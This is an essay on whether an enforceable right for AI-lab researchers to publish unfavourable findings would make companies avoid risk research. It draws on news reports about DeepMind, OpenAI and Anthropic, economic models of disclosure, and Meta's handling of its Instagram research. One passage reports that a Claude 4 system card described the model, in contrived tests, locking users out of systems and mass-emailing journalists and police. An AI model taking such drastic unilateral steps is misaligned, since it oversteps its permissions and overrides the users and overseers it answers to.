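# Would guaranteed publication rights discourage AI labs from studying their own risks?

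## What would a guaranteed right to publish be, and why might it backfire?

AI companies employ researchers to study the harms their products may cause, and each company decides how much of that work to make public. Some people want to give these researchers a guaranteed right to publish. One worry is that a company may stop studying the risks of its products if it can no longer keep bad findings private.

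A researcher at a company with a popular chatbot might propose to study whether the chatbot makes its users dependent on it. She wants to follow several thousand people for six months to see whether heavy users find it hard to cut down and whether they see less of their friends. Her manager has to approve the staff time and the access to user data. If the company can block publication, approving the study carries fairly little risk, because the product team can respond to a bad result by changing the chatbot without telling anyone outside the company why. If the researcher has a right to publish, the manager knows before the study starts that even a bad result may end up in a journal, a newspaper and a lawsuit. The manager may well approve the study anyway. But if the manager refuses, neither the company nor the public learns what the study would have found, and a chatbot that the product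 team might have quietly fixed stays as it is.

The case is invented, but its subject is ordinary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, says its societal impacts team studies how AI affects people's wellbeing and relationships and publishes what it learns.

### What the right covers

A publication right, in the sense that matters here, is an enforceable entitlement of a researcher to publish findings that the employer cannot veto because they are unfavourable. "Enforceable" means that the researcher can go to a court or an arbitrator if the company refuses, so a manager's promise or a line on a website doesn't count. The right leaves room for other kinds of review. A company could still strike out a recipe for a pathogen, a user's private messages or the design of an unreleased model. It could not hold a paper back because the paper makes the product look dangerous. The right matters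 mostly for adverse findings, meaning research results which suggest that a company's own product or conduct is riskier than people believed. (Companies rarely need forcing to release good news.)

In practice, the reasons for objecting to a paper overlap. A paper on how a chatbot keeps people talking is unfavorable to the lab and may also be useful to a competitor, so a reviewer who dislikes it for the first reason can cite the second.

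Mandatory disclosure requires the company to reveal what it knows, whether or not any employee wants that, while under a publication right, findings become public only if a researcher chooses to write them up and sign them.

Whistleblower protection shields people from retaliation when they report danger or lawbreaking. Current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies asked for it in a 2024 open letter, which Wired covered in *OpenAI Employees Warn of a Culture of Risk and Retaliation* (Knight, 2024). The dependence study would probably fall outside such protection, because a finding that heavy users feel lonelier after six months exposes no crime or emergency, and a researcher who wants to publish it isn't accusing anyone.

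A leaker has no right to release the material and risks being fired or sued. Leaks tend to include drafts and internal messages as well as finished studies. For a manager, though, the fear of a leak and a publication right pose much the same problem, so how companies behave after leaks is relevant evidence.

The right belongs to employees. Outside evaluators with employee-like access inside an AI company, an arrangement called embedded assessment, publish under the terms of their own contracts.

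### Who decides on publication now

At the main labs, the company decides whether research is published. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to give their researchers a guaranteed right to publish, and most of what outsiders know about internal review comes from current and former staff who talked to journalists.

The fullest account concerns Google DeepMind, an AI lab with a long tradition of open research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its vetting of papers, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication, according to Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications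 to maintain AI edge* (2025). Three former scientists told the newspaper that the lab was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that showed Google's Gemini model to be weaker than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Some papers were never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The lab also held back some work on the weaknesses of other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile, and Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions OpenAI's models among those systems.

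DeepMind answered that it still shares a great deal of research and has to balance that against its competitive interests, and it acknowledged that the policy had changed. So nobody seriously disputes that the lab has a veto and uses it. It is less clear how the veto affects risk research, because most of the reported examples are about competition, and a paper showing that Gemini scores below GPT-4 differs from one showing that Gemini harms people. A reviewer who blocks the first kind of paper would presumably object to the second, but that is a guess.

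It is unclear whether DeepMind's 2025 publication rules survived its later restructuring. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company had undergone a major restructuring after model delays and a string of departures. The same month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google moved an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists. Some people inside Google feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

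Those rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to attract and keep researchers. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the data firm Zeki showing that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly twelve, and that a quarter of those who left in the past year had gone to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers think the tighter rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The timing is consistent with that, and one former scientist had told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish kills a researcher's career. But the model delays and the restructuring happened in the same period, so the figures can't show how much of the change was due to the publication rules.

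In November 2026 DeepMind's staff were arguing with management about another restraint, a contract clause that forbids them to disparage the company even after they leave. Dozens of employees joined a discussion group about it, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Wilkins (2026), *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had begun to drop the clause from new contracts without changing the old ones. Removing the clause would free people to criticise Google, but it would not entitle them to publish a study that uses Google's data and that Google's reviewers have rejected.

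For OpenAI there are only complaints, with no comparable account of the rules. Fortune (2024) reported in October 2024 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had rebuked the board member Helen Toner for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The rebuke became public after the board briefly removed Altman in 2023. In an earlier Fortune (2024) article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and said communications staff had growing influence. When Miles Brundage, the head of policy research, left in October 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

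The most specific complaint is about economics. In late 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about negative findings from its economic research team, such as those on jobs that AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees left over this, including the data scientist Tom Cunningham. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Most of these accounts come from people who left unhappy or spoke anonymously, and none describes a written policy. If they are accurate, OpenAI kept publishing economic research but preferred favorable findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. In October 2026 three researchers accused the company of firing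 them for warning about AI's dangers, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* (2026).

Anthropic's stated practice is the most open of the three. Deep Ganguli, who leads its nine-person societal impacts team, told The Verge that his job is to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons to keep quiet, and to share them with the world. The Verge found no direct counterpart at OpenAI or Meta, according to a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Still, management chose this policy and could reverse it. Very little is public about how Anthropic reviews individual papers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an incoming employee mentions showing that personal essay to the company's communications staff before posting it, but this is very weak evidence of how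 Anthropic would treat an awkward dataset. The industry is generally moving towards keeping more research private, as Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* observed early in 2026.

### The worry as an argument

Laid out in steps, the worry goes like this:

1. Adverse findings cost the company something when outsiders learn of them.
2. A publication right makes it more likely that outsiders will learn of them.
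3. The company controls whether the research happens, who does it and what they write down.
4. So a company whose researchers have the right will do less of this research, record less of it, or relocate it.

A guaranteed right to publish would discourage research only if, for at least some studies, the added risk of publication outweighs what the company gains by knowing the answer. Economists have modelled this trade-off formally. A company that badly wants to know whether its chatbot makes people dependent will run the study despite the risk.

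*Avoidance* here means any response that keeps adverse findings from existing or keeps them outside the right's coverage. In the dependence case, the manager could decline to investigate and fund a customer satisfaction survey instead. Or the team could discuss the usage data in a meeting and write nothing down. Or the company could relocate the work by having its lawyers commission the study from a contractor, or by giving it to a product analytics team whose members don't count as researchers under the right. These responses do different amounts of damage. A company that relocates a study still learns the result and can fix the product. If the team only discusses the data, the knowledge lasts about as long as its members stay in their jobs. If nobody investigates, the company has no findings to act on.

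To tell whether adverse findings hurt companies, we have to look at what happened in court, with regulators and with customers after such findings came out. In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents in a stage called discovery, and a plaintiff who blames a chatbot for a breakdown would ask for the dependence study at once. How much the study then hurts the company depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it was careless, and a warning that managers read and ignored is good evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was, so its prior knowledge matters much less to whether it owes anything. A company therefore has more reason to fear its own internal documents under negligence, although failing to look for risks can count as careless too. Legal privilege keeps certain communications with lawyers,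 and work prepared for litigation, out of discovery, which makes the legal department an obvious place to move a study.

One way publishing can hurt a lab is through bad press. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 4 (a document describing a model's tests) that, in contrived scenarios where users were engaged in serious wrongdoing, the model would sometimes lock them out of systems or send mass emails to journalists and the police. Some observers thought the press then punished Anthropic for publishing what other labs kept to themselves. DeepMind's reported reluctance to show Gemini losing to GPT-4 also suggests that managers expect unflattering results to hurt the lab, whether or not they are right.

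A publication right may not bring out more findings. Legal discovery and leaks already expose some of them, so estimating what the right would add requires knowing how often companies now block adverse papers and how often researchers who are free to publish such papers do so. A team that already publishes its awkward results would gain little. The right could change a lot at a lab that holds many papers back, but that lab would also have the strongest motive to avoid studying its risks. Researchers may also leave the right unused because they want a promotion or a good reference. One DeepMind employee said of the non-disparagement clause that, if Google can't enforce it, its purpose is to intimidate. If researchers keep quiet because of a clause that can't be enforced, they may still keep quiet when they have an enforceable right to publish.

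The company has the most control over discretionary research, meaning studies it can drop without breaking any duty. It has less control over research required by a law, a contract or a release decision. The dependence study is discretionary, so its manager can reject it simply by citing other priorities. If the company's release rules require a test of whether a new model helps people build weapons, a manager can't cancel the test for fear of the result, though a narrow or half-hearted version may still be possible. The relevant evidence is how much of a lab's risk research someone outside the lab can require. A company can also hold back research without refusing it. ITdaily reports that DeepMind teams working on commercial Gemini products have more access to resources than research teams do. A study can fail for lack of computing time even if nobody forbids it.

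The best evidence on avoidance would come from comparing the same companies before and after their findings became harder to contain. The comparison would cover how many risk studies they started, what their staff put in writing, and how much of the work went through lawyers or contractors. A fall in the number of studies would not be conclusive, since companies also cut research to save money. Relocation should be the easiest form of avoidance to trace, through budgets and organisation charts. A move like the transfer of Google's responsibility team would show up there, although no report suggests that Google made it to escape disclosure. Avoidance is hardest to detect when a researcher never proposes a study because she can guess the answer.

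## Why would having to reveal bad results make a company test less?

Economists have formally modeled the worry that disclosure discourages testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compare a company that must disclose what it finds with one that may keep quiet. A researcher's right to publish lies somewhere between those two cases, and the model extends to it fairly easily.

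### The model

Each company in the model sells a product that does its buyers an average harm of h, measured in money. (A product that does $100 of damage to one buyer in ten has an h of $10.) At first, companies and buyers know only how likely each value of h is. A company can pay k for a study that reveals its own h, and k varies between companies. Buyers subtract the harm they expect from what the product is worth to them, so the more harm they expect, the fewer of them buy and the less the company earns. π(h) is the company's profit when buyers believe the harm is h, leaving out the cost of the study.

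Suppose the company must reveal whatever it finds. If it does the study it will earn π(h), and before it sees the result it can expect the average of those profits, E(π(h)). If it doesn't do the study, it has nothing to reveal. Buyers understand this and expect average harm, so the company earns π(E(h)). The study is therefore worth

E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

to the company, which goes ahead if k is no higher than that. The two terms look nearly the same, but E(π(h)) is the average profit over all the possible levels of harm, and π(E(h)) is the profit at the average level of harm. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the difference is always positive. A company that knows its product is safe can charge more for it, and a company that knows its product is dangerous can cut the price. That is worth something even when everybody else learns the result too.

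If the company is allowed to stay silent, it will reveal a good result and hide a bad one. Buyers who hear nothing can't tell whether the company never tested or got a bad result. They expect more harm than the average product causes, but less than they would if they knew the company was hiding something. Silence therefore helps a company with a bad result, because buyers treat it the same as one that never tested.

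Polinsky and Shavell show that a study is worth more to a company when silence is allowed. One reason is that the company can hide a bad result. The other is that buyers are slightly suspicious of every silent company, so a company that never did the study earns less than it would under mandatory disclosure. This gives it more reason to do the study and dispel that suspicion.

Either rule can leave society better off, depending on the numbers, and the article gives an example of each outcome. In both examples, the product does harm of either 4 or 6, 90% of buyers value it at 5 and 10% value it at 7, and a study costs 0.2 for half of the companies and 1 for the rest. If 80% of products are the safer kind, the companies with cheap studies test under either rule, so allowing secrecy only leaves buyers less informed. Social welfare is 0.79 with mandatory disclosure and 0.70 without it. If only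 25% of products are the safer kind, a study is worth 0.175 under mandatory disclosure, so no company pays 0.2 for one. If companies may hide bad results, a study is worth 0.218, so those with cheap studies test, and welfare rises from 0.15 to about 0.163.

That improvement comes entirely from good results. More companies test, some find that their product is safe, and wary people start buying it. The companies that find a problem stay silent, and in this model they can't repair the product either. This weakens the objection to a publication right meant to bring risks to light, because secrecy produces more studies but the public never sees the bad results. The argument that secrecy reduces harm also requires companies to do something useful with those results in private.

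Polinsky and Shavell also note that the problem would disappear if the government could regulate testing perfectly, because it could order every worthwhile study and make companies publish them all. Actual rules require much less. US regulations require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and they don't require any test of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A regulator can only require the tests it has thought of, so even where the law requires testing, much research remains voluntary.

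### An illustration with numbers

The figures below are hypothetical. If buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the product costs nothing to make, the company's profit is (1−h)²/4, where h is the harm. The harm is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. For simplicity, buyers take silence to mean that the company did no study, and they assume the average harm of 0.2.

The company then earns 0.25 if buyers know the product is harmless, 0.09 if they know it is harmful, and 0.16 if they hear nothing. Compared with silence, a good result is worth 0.09 and a published bad result costs 0.07. If bad news stays secret, the study is worth half of 0.09, or 0.045. If bad news always comes out, the company also has to count half of 0.07 as a loss, which leaves 0.010. (The formula for mandatory disclosure gives the same answer: the average profit is 0.17, and the profit at average harm is 0.16.)

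A publication right falls between these cases, because a bad result may or may not reach the public. Call the probability that it does p. The study is then worth

0.045 − 0.035p.

A study that costs 0.03 is worth doing when p is low, and the company drops it once p passes about 0.43.

So far the company has used the result only to set its price and to advertise. Suppose it can also use the result to fix the product, and that this adds 0.03 on average to the value of the study. The study is now worth 0.075 − 0.035p. Even if every bad result comes out, the study is worth 0.040, which is more than it costs, so the company does it whatever p is. A benefit of 0.02 from fixing the product would have been enough.

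A right to publish reduces the study's value only to the extent that it raises p, which is already above zero. If a bad result has a 10% chance of leaking and the right raises that to 40%, the study is still worth 0.031 without any fix, and the company runs it. If the right raises the chance from 30% to 60%, the company drops a study it would otherwise have run. If the chance is already 50%, the company drops the study even without the right.

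How far p rises depends on how often researchers use the right. Suppose that 20% of bad results leak anyway, and that researchers publish half of those that would otherwise have stayed private. Then p is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, and the manager rejects the study. If researchers publish only a fifth of them, p is 0.36 and the manager approves it. The right therefore discourages testing least when researchers rarely use it, but that is also when it brings out the fewest findings. The manager has to guess how often researchers will publish when deciding whether to approve a study, and one very public quarrel over a paper could change that guess for every later study.

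*The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about rules that companies can break. In its model, a company that conceals information risks being detected and fined. Stricter enforcement makes selective reporting less attractive, but it also leads the company to search for less information. The probability of detection plays much the same role in that model as p does here.

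Society can be better off when a company drops a study. Polinsky and Shavell show that with this kind of demand, the company's gain under mandatory disclosure is exactly half of the social gain, so the study in the example is worth 0.02 to society, less than the 0.03 it costs. If the study only helps people decide whether to buy, society is better off without it, and the company would run it under secrecy mainly for the chance to advertise. But the 0.02 excludes any repair to the product and any benefit to people who never buy it, which are probably the larger part of the value of research on AI risk.

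### Whether buyers punish silence

The buyers in the illustration are naive, but in the oldest models of disclosure they are as suspicious as possible. Sanford Grossman assumed in 1981 that every seller knows the quality of its own product. The best of the silent sellers then always gains by disclosing, which lowers buyers' opinion of those who stay silent. The next best then discloses too, and so on, until buyers conclude that any seller still silent has the worst product. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, a right to publish would add nothing, because buyers would already assume the worst about anything a company kept to itself.

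Unravelling stops when some sellers really don't know how good their product is. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) assumed that testing is free, so a silent company can't plausibly say it didn't test because of the expense. When testing costs money, that excuse becomes believable. Farrell (1985), in *Voluntary disclosure*, and Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, observed that people have more reason to seek information when they don't have to disclose it. Polinsky and Shavell later proved that the extra information can leave society better off, and added the analysis of liability.

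Suspicion makes a surprisingly large difference in the illustration. Suppose that half of all companies can do the study for 0.03, that it is far too expensive for the rest, and that buyers expect every company that can do it cheaply to do it. If nothing leaks, buyers who hear nothing expect harm of about 0.27 instead of 0.2. A silent company earns 0.134, and the study is worth 0.058 instead of 0.045. The companies with cheap studies keep testing until p passes about 0.69, rather than 0.43.

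Between 0.43 and 0.69, whether companies test depends on what buyers expect. Companies test if buyers expect them to, because staying silent would then hurt them. If buyers expect no testing, silence does no harm and companies don't test. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, find multiple equilibria of this kind in their own model of sellers who can investigate before a sale. Two industries with the same disclosure rules could therefore test very different amounts.

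Real buyers often don't seem to punish silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) starts from the observation that companies volunteer little information about quality, although in theory market forces can push them to. For *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021), researchers sent out 12,301 job applications that varied in what they revealed about the applicant's degree classification. Employers' responses didn't support the idea that people treat silence as the worst possible news. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) found that merely describing a market as competitive led buyers in an experiment to abandon their scepticism. Choosing a job applicant isn't much like choosing a chatbot, but AI is an intensely competitive market. If the experimental result carries over, AI customers are closer to the naive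 buyers in the illustration. A lab that hasn't looked for a problem would then lose nothing by staying silent, so it would have less reason to test. Public registers of studies might help by showing outsiders which labs have looked.

Investors may be less forgiving than customers when a company stays silent. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) models a company whose share price falls the longer its manager says nothing, because investors increasingly suspect that he is hiding bad news. Eventually the manager starts paying for information, hoping to find good news to announce. But if he must reveal everything he knows on a fixed date, he stops looking shortly before it. An AI lab that had to publish all its findings on the day it released a model might likewise stop investigating awkward questions in the last weeks before release, when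 the answers would be most useful.

### Companies that already suspect the answer

In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, a company knows no more than its customers until it pays for a study. That is hard to believe of an AI lab, where the manager who has to approve the dependence study may have seen months of usage data and many complaints.

Bar-Gill and Porat imagine a woman selling her house who suspects, after living there for ten years, that there is water under the foundations. She could hire a surveyor to find out, but if the law makes her show buyers the report, she may prefer not to, because she can then sell at the price of a house that nobody has examined. Owners who are confident that their foundations are dry do hire surveyors, so most inspections are of houses with nothing to repair, and the houses that most need a survey don't get one.

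The same thing happens in the illustration if the manager's estimate of the odds differs from the buyers'. The buyers in the table are still naive and assume average harm when they hear nothing. A fix is worth 0.06 when the result is bad, or the earlier 0.03 on average when the odds are even. The company does the study if the figure is at least 0.03.

| Manager's estimate of the chance of a bad result | Value if bad news stays secret | Value if bad news always comes out | Value if it always comes out and the company can fix the product |
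|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.072 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 80% | 0.018 | −0.038 | 0.010 |

A manager who expects good news approves the study whatever the rule. A manager who expects bad news and can't keep it secret would rather not find out. The chance to fix the product makes the study more appealing, but this manager still drops it once p passes about 0.64, and would run it at every p only if a fix were worth about 0.085 each time. The benefit of fixing the product therefore outweighs the fear of publicity in the middle row of the table, but it may not in the bottom row, where an outsider would most want the study done.

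Buyers could partly correct for this. Polinsky and Shavell note that if companies have private hunches, buyers should expect above-average harm from a company that hasn't tested. That only works if buyers think about why the company didn't test, and the evidence above gives little reason to think they do.

Bar-Gill and Porat also consider repairs that sellers make before the sale. A right to keep quiet does some good if buyers can't see the repair, because more sellers investigate and some of them fix what they find. If buyers can see it, the repair itself reveals the problem, and the right is no better than a duty to disclose. Chatbots seem closer to the case where buyers can't see the repair, because labs change them so often that one more change reveals very little. This is probably the best theoretical argument for letting labs keep some findings to themselves, but it assumes that labs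 act on those findings.

Their article also proposes a compromise: the seller may stay silent during negotiations but must reveal everything once the contract is signed. Sellers then investigate more than if they had to disclose before the sale, but less than if they never had to disclose. Buyers learn the bad news late, but often early enough to repair the damage. In the basic model, the compromise is always better than permanent secrecy, and in some cases it is also better than immediate disclosure. A publication right with a waiting period might work similarly, although chatbot users return to the product repeatedly and there is no single moment of sale.

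### How much of the benefit the company captures

Shavell concluded in 1994 that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable when sellers gather the information, and that voluntary disclosure makes people gather too much of it. In 2010, he and Polinsky found that either rule could be better. The results differ largely because of how much of the information's value the seller captures. In the 1994 model, the seller has all the bargaining power and can charge the buyer for the full value of what it has learned, so it does every study worth doing even when it must disclose. A company that sells to many different customers at a single price usually captures only part of that value. It therefore tends to test too little under mandatory disclosure, and the freedom to hide bad results acts as a crude subsidy for testing. AI labs surely capture only a small part of what society gains from research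 on AI risk, since competitors and regulators can use published findings without paying for them. The labs are therefore likely to do too little of this research under any disclosure rule.

Mandatory disclosure can even lead a company to test more than voluntary disclosure would. Schweizer's *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* (2017) shows that if only the other party benefits directly from the information, people gather less of it when they may keep quiet. His *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem* (2013) works through a case in which the deal makes no sense without the information. A comparable situation would be a hospital that won't buy a diagnostic system until somebody has tested it. Under mandatory disclosure, a seller that hasn't tested earns nothing. If silence is allowed, a silent seller earns the same whether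 or not it has tested, so hiding results brings no extra profit, and a seller that hasn't tested earns at least as much as it would under mandatory disclosure.

This result probably applies to some sales of AI systems to cautious institutions, but I doubt it applies to the dependence study, since people sign up for chatbots without asking to see any research. When a deal would make sense anyway, Schweizer finds that the comparison can go either way, unless the party with the information has all the bargaining power. In that case, the usual ranking holds again.

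### How liability changes the answer

The analysis so far assumes that the company doesn't have to compensate anyone it harms. Polinsky and Shavell find that a negligence rule changes almost nothing. Under that rule a careful company isn't liable, so in their model every company takes exactly the care the courts require and never pays damages. Buyers still bear the harm and want to know about it, and the company still gains from hiding bad news.

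That result assumes that courts know precisely how much care is enough, and that companies choose their level of care before they learn what the study found. Neither assumption fits a real lawsuit, where an ignored warning counts against the company, so the model probably understates how much managers fear a bad result. However, Bar-Gill and Porat show that holding sellers responsible for what they should have known could in theory lead every seller to investigate exactly when it should. They doubt this would work in practice, because a court can rarely tell what the seller suspected at the time.

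Under strict liability, buyers know that they will be compensated for harm, so they no longer care how risky the product is, and the company loses no sales when bad news comes out. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. In the illustration, the study is worth 0.010 at every p, because the company now bears the h that buyers used to subtract. The company no longer fears publicity, but it also can't profit from advertising a good result, and it still won't run a study that costs 0.03 unless it can use the results to make the product safer. Strict liability gives it a strong reason to do that, since cutting the harm from 0.4 to zero would raise its profit from 0.09 to 0.25, less the cost of the repair, even if no customer heard about it.

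A company can even have a reason to publicise bad news. Polinsky and Shavell find that a strictly liable company wants users to know about a risk if they can protect themselves, say by taking a drug with meals, and can't claim compensation when they fail to. A lab that had to pay for the effects of dependence might want heavy users to hear about the study and take breaks.

Earlier work also favours strict liability. Shavell found that it leads people to learn as much about the risks they create as society would want, both in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) and in an article with Louis Kaplow the same year. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) argue in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that insurance complicates this. Someone who doesn't know how dangerous their activity is can buy cover at an average price, while someone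 who has found out that it is very dangerous has to pay more. Learning the risk can therefore leave a person worse off, even though the information would help them take better precautions.

Strict liability removes the fear of disclosure only if victims receive full compensation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that whoever causes an accident can pay for the worst possible damage, which is false for catastrophic harm. A company with $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it. Buyers who expect to bear the rest then have reason to care about the risk, so hiding it becomes profitable again. The company also saves nothing by preventing losses it could never have paid for, so it has less reason to look for them. For ordinary harms, the cause can also be hard to prove. A man who has lost touch with his friends after a year of heavy chatbot use would have to show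 that the chatbot was the cause, and if most people like him can't, the company pays for only a fraction of the harm.

The worst AI risks also fall largely on people who aren't customers. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, bad news hurts a company because its buyers fear for themselves. If a chatbot helps a stranger build a weapon, most of the victims will never have paid for the chatbot, and its users have no selfish reason to stop using it. Publishing a study of that risk might therefore lose the lab few sales. The lab would instead fear a new law or an order to withdraw the chatbot, and Polinsky and Shavell's model includes neither. The illustration can still describe such a case if the loss of 0.07 from a published bad result stands for the cost of regulation. But then customers' suspicion of silence doesn't encourage the lab to run the study, and its decision depends almost entirely on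 what it gains by knowing the answer.

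## What did Meta do after its research on user harm leaked?

On 14 September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published a story about Instagram based on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee of Instagram's owner, Facebook (renamed Meta that October). Haugen revealed her identity a few weeks later. In one of the company's own studies, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. After the leak, managers could no longer assume that a finding like this would stay inside the company, and a publication right would put them in the same position.

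### The emails

The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote to senior colleagues that recent events had made him consider changing the company's approach to research on social issues. He marked the email "privileged and confidential", but New Mexico's attorney general obtained it through discovery, and it became public in February 2026. digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* reproduces The Verge's article on the email and the replies.

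Zuckerberg thought that companies which studied harm less also got less criticism. He wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had worked surprisingly well for it. He suspected that YouTube deliberately avoided studying harm, and thought Twitter and Snap might lack the resources to do so. Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than its rivals, and he believed this made people think its platforms contained more. He felt Meta deserved praise for its research, but expected journalists to use the results as proof that it was doing too little.

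In the economic experiments, buyers often failed to hold silence against a seller. Zuckerberg had reached much the same conclusion from experience.

Zuckerberg was partly guessing about his rivals. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* objects that Apple doesn't run a social network, and that it offers research-based features such as Screen Time and tools for children's accounts. The Verge noted that YouTube has a panel of independent experts on young users. But a chief executive deciding how much research to fund acts on what he believes about his rivals, even if he is wrong.

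At least two of the executives who replied wanted the work to continue. Javier Olivan, then vice-president of central products, expected more leaks but still thought that trying to understand the problems was the responsible thing to do. He suggested limiting the research to areas where the company could see a clear correlation between the use of its products and the problem. But the company would often need a study to find out whether there was a correlation, so his rule would have protected research on known problems and restricted the exploratory work that finds new ones.

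David Ginsberg, another vice-president, largely agreed with Olivan. He added that the internal work helped the company provide a good product, apart from any benefit to society. In the economic model, this benefit to the product can keep a study worthwhile even when every bad result becomes public.

A few days later Guy Rosen, who led the company's work against harmful content and abuse, listed some options with their pros and cons. One was to centralise the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, which would give the company better control over who saw their material. The most extreme was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when the company needed a study. Rosen called the list a preliminary exercise, and the executives recommended centralising.

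They planned to announce the change shortly after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the plan would leak and make it look as if he had been hiding something, and the company announced it before he testified.

News reports differ on how far Zuckerberg wanted to go. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) describes him as asking whether the company should stop researching mental health harms. The passages quoted by The Verge are milder and mention only changing the approach. Either way, within days of the leak the company's leaders were considering an option that would have disbanded some of its research teams, and they rejected it. The fact that they considered it supports the worry about publication rights, because it shows managers thinking about avoiding research as soon as their findings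 became harder to contain. Their decision to reject it suggests that the benefits of knowing can persuade a company to continue, at least when the people arguing for research include executives responsible for the product.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told The Verge that the company was proud of its research and used it to make improvements, such as teen accounts with built-in protections.

### What researchers described later

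The emails end with a decision to reorganise, and most of what outsiders know about the following years comes from whistleblowers and lawsuits. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about research on Meta's virtual-reality products. According to their disclosures, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children and harassment, within weeks of Haugen's leak. To reduce the risk, its lawyers suggested that researchers either involve a lawyer, so that legal privilege might cover their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

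Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher in the virtual-reality division, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. He described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenage boy said adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his superiors ordered the researchers to delete the evidence.

Meta rejected the employees' account, saying it rested on a few selectively leaked documents. The company said privacy law can require it to delete data about children under 13 collected without a parent's consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and wellbeing.

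If that figure is right, research in the division didn't stop. But a count of approved studies leaves out the proposals that managers rejected and the questions that researchers decided not to ask. Meta also gave no comparable figure for the years before the leak, so outsiders can't tell whether the number of studies rose or fell.

The attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued Meta over harm to teenagers and asked to see what the company's lawyers had told its researchers. In October 2025, D.C. judge Yvonne Williams ruled that privilege didn't protect certain communications from late 2022 and 2023, in which lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice that a client sought to further a crime or fraud. The ruling decided only what Meta had to hand over, not whether it was liable.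 Meta disagreed, called the conversations routine, and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

Families had begun suing Meta over harm to teenagers before the lawyers gave this advice, so the leak may have had little to do with it. The advice also makes more sense as a response to lawsuits than to leaks, because privilege can keep a document out of a trial but can't stop an employee from sending it to a journalist. Centralising protects better against leaks, because it leaves fewer people able to leak a study. It doesn't help much against lawsuits, since a court can demand documents from a small team as easily as from a large one.

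The best-known study that Meta stopped is Project Mercury, which became public in November 2025 through court filings by school districts and other plaintiffs. Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to study how people are affected when they stop using Facebook. According to the filings, people who stayed off it for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs say Meta then cancelled further work and withheld the results, although some of its staff believed the effect was real. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

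People in such a study know they have given up Facebook, and some may report feeling better because they expect to, so Meta's explanation has some merit. But if Meta had wanted to know the answer, it could have designed a better study. The filings accuse it of dropping the subject instead.

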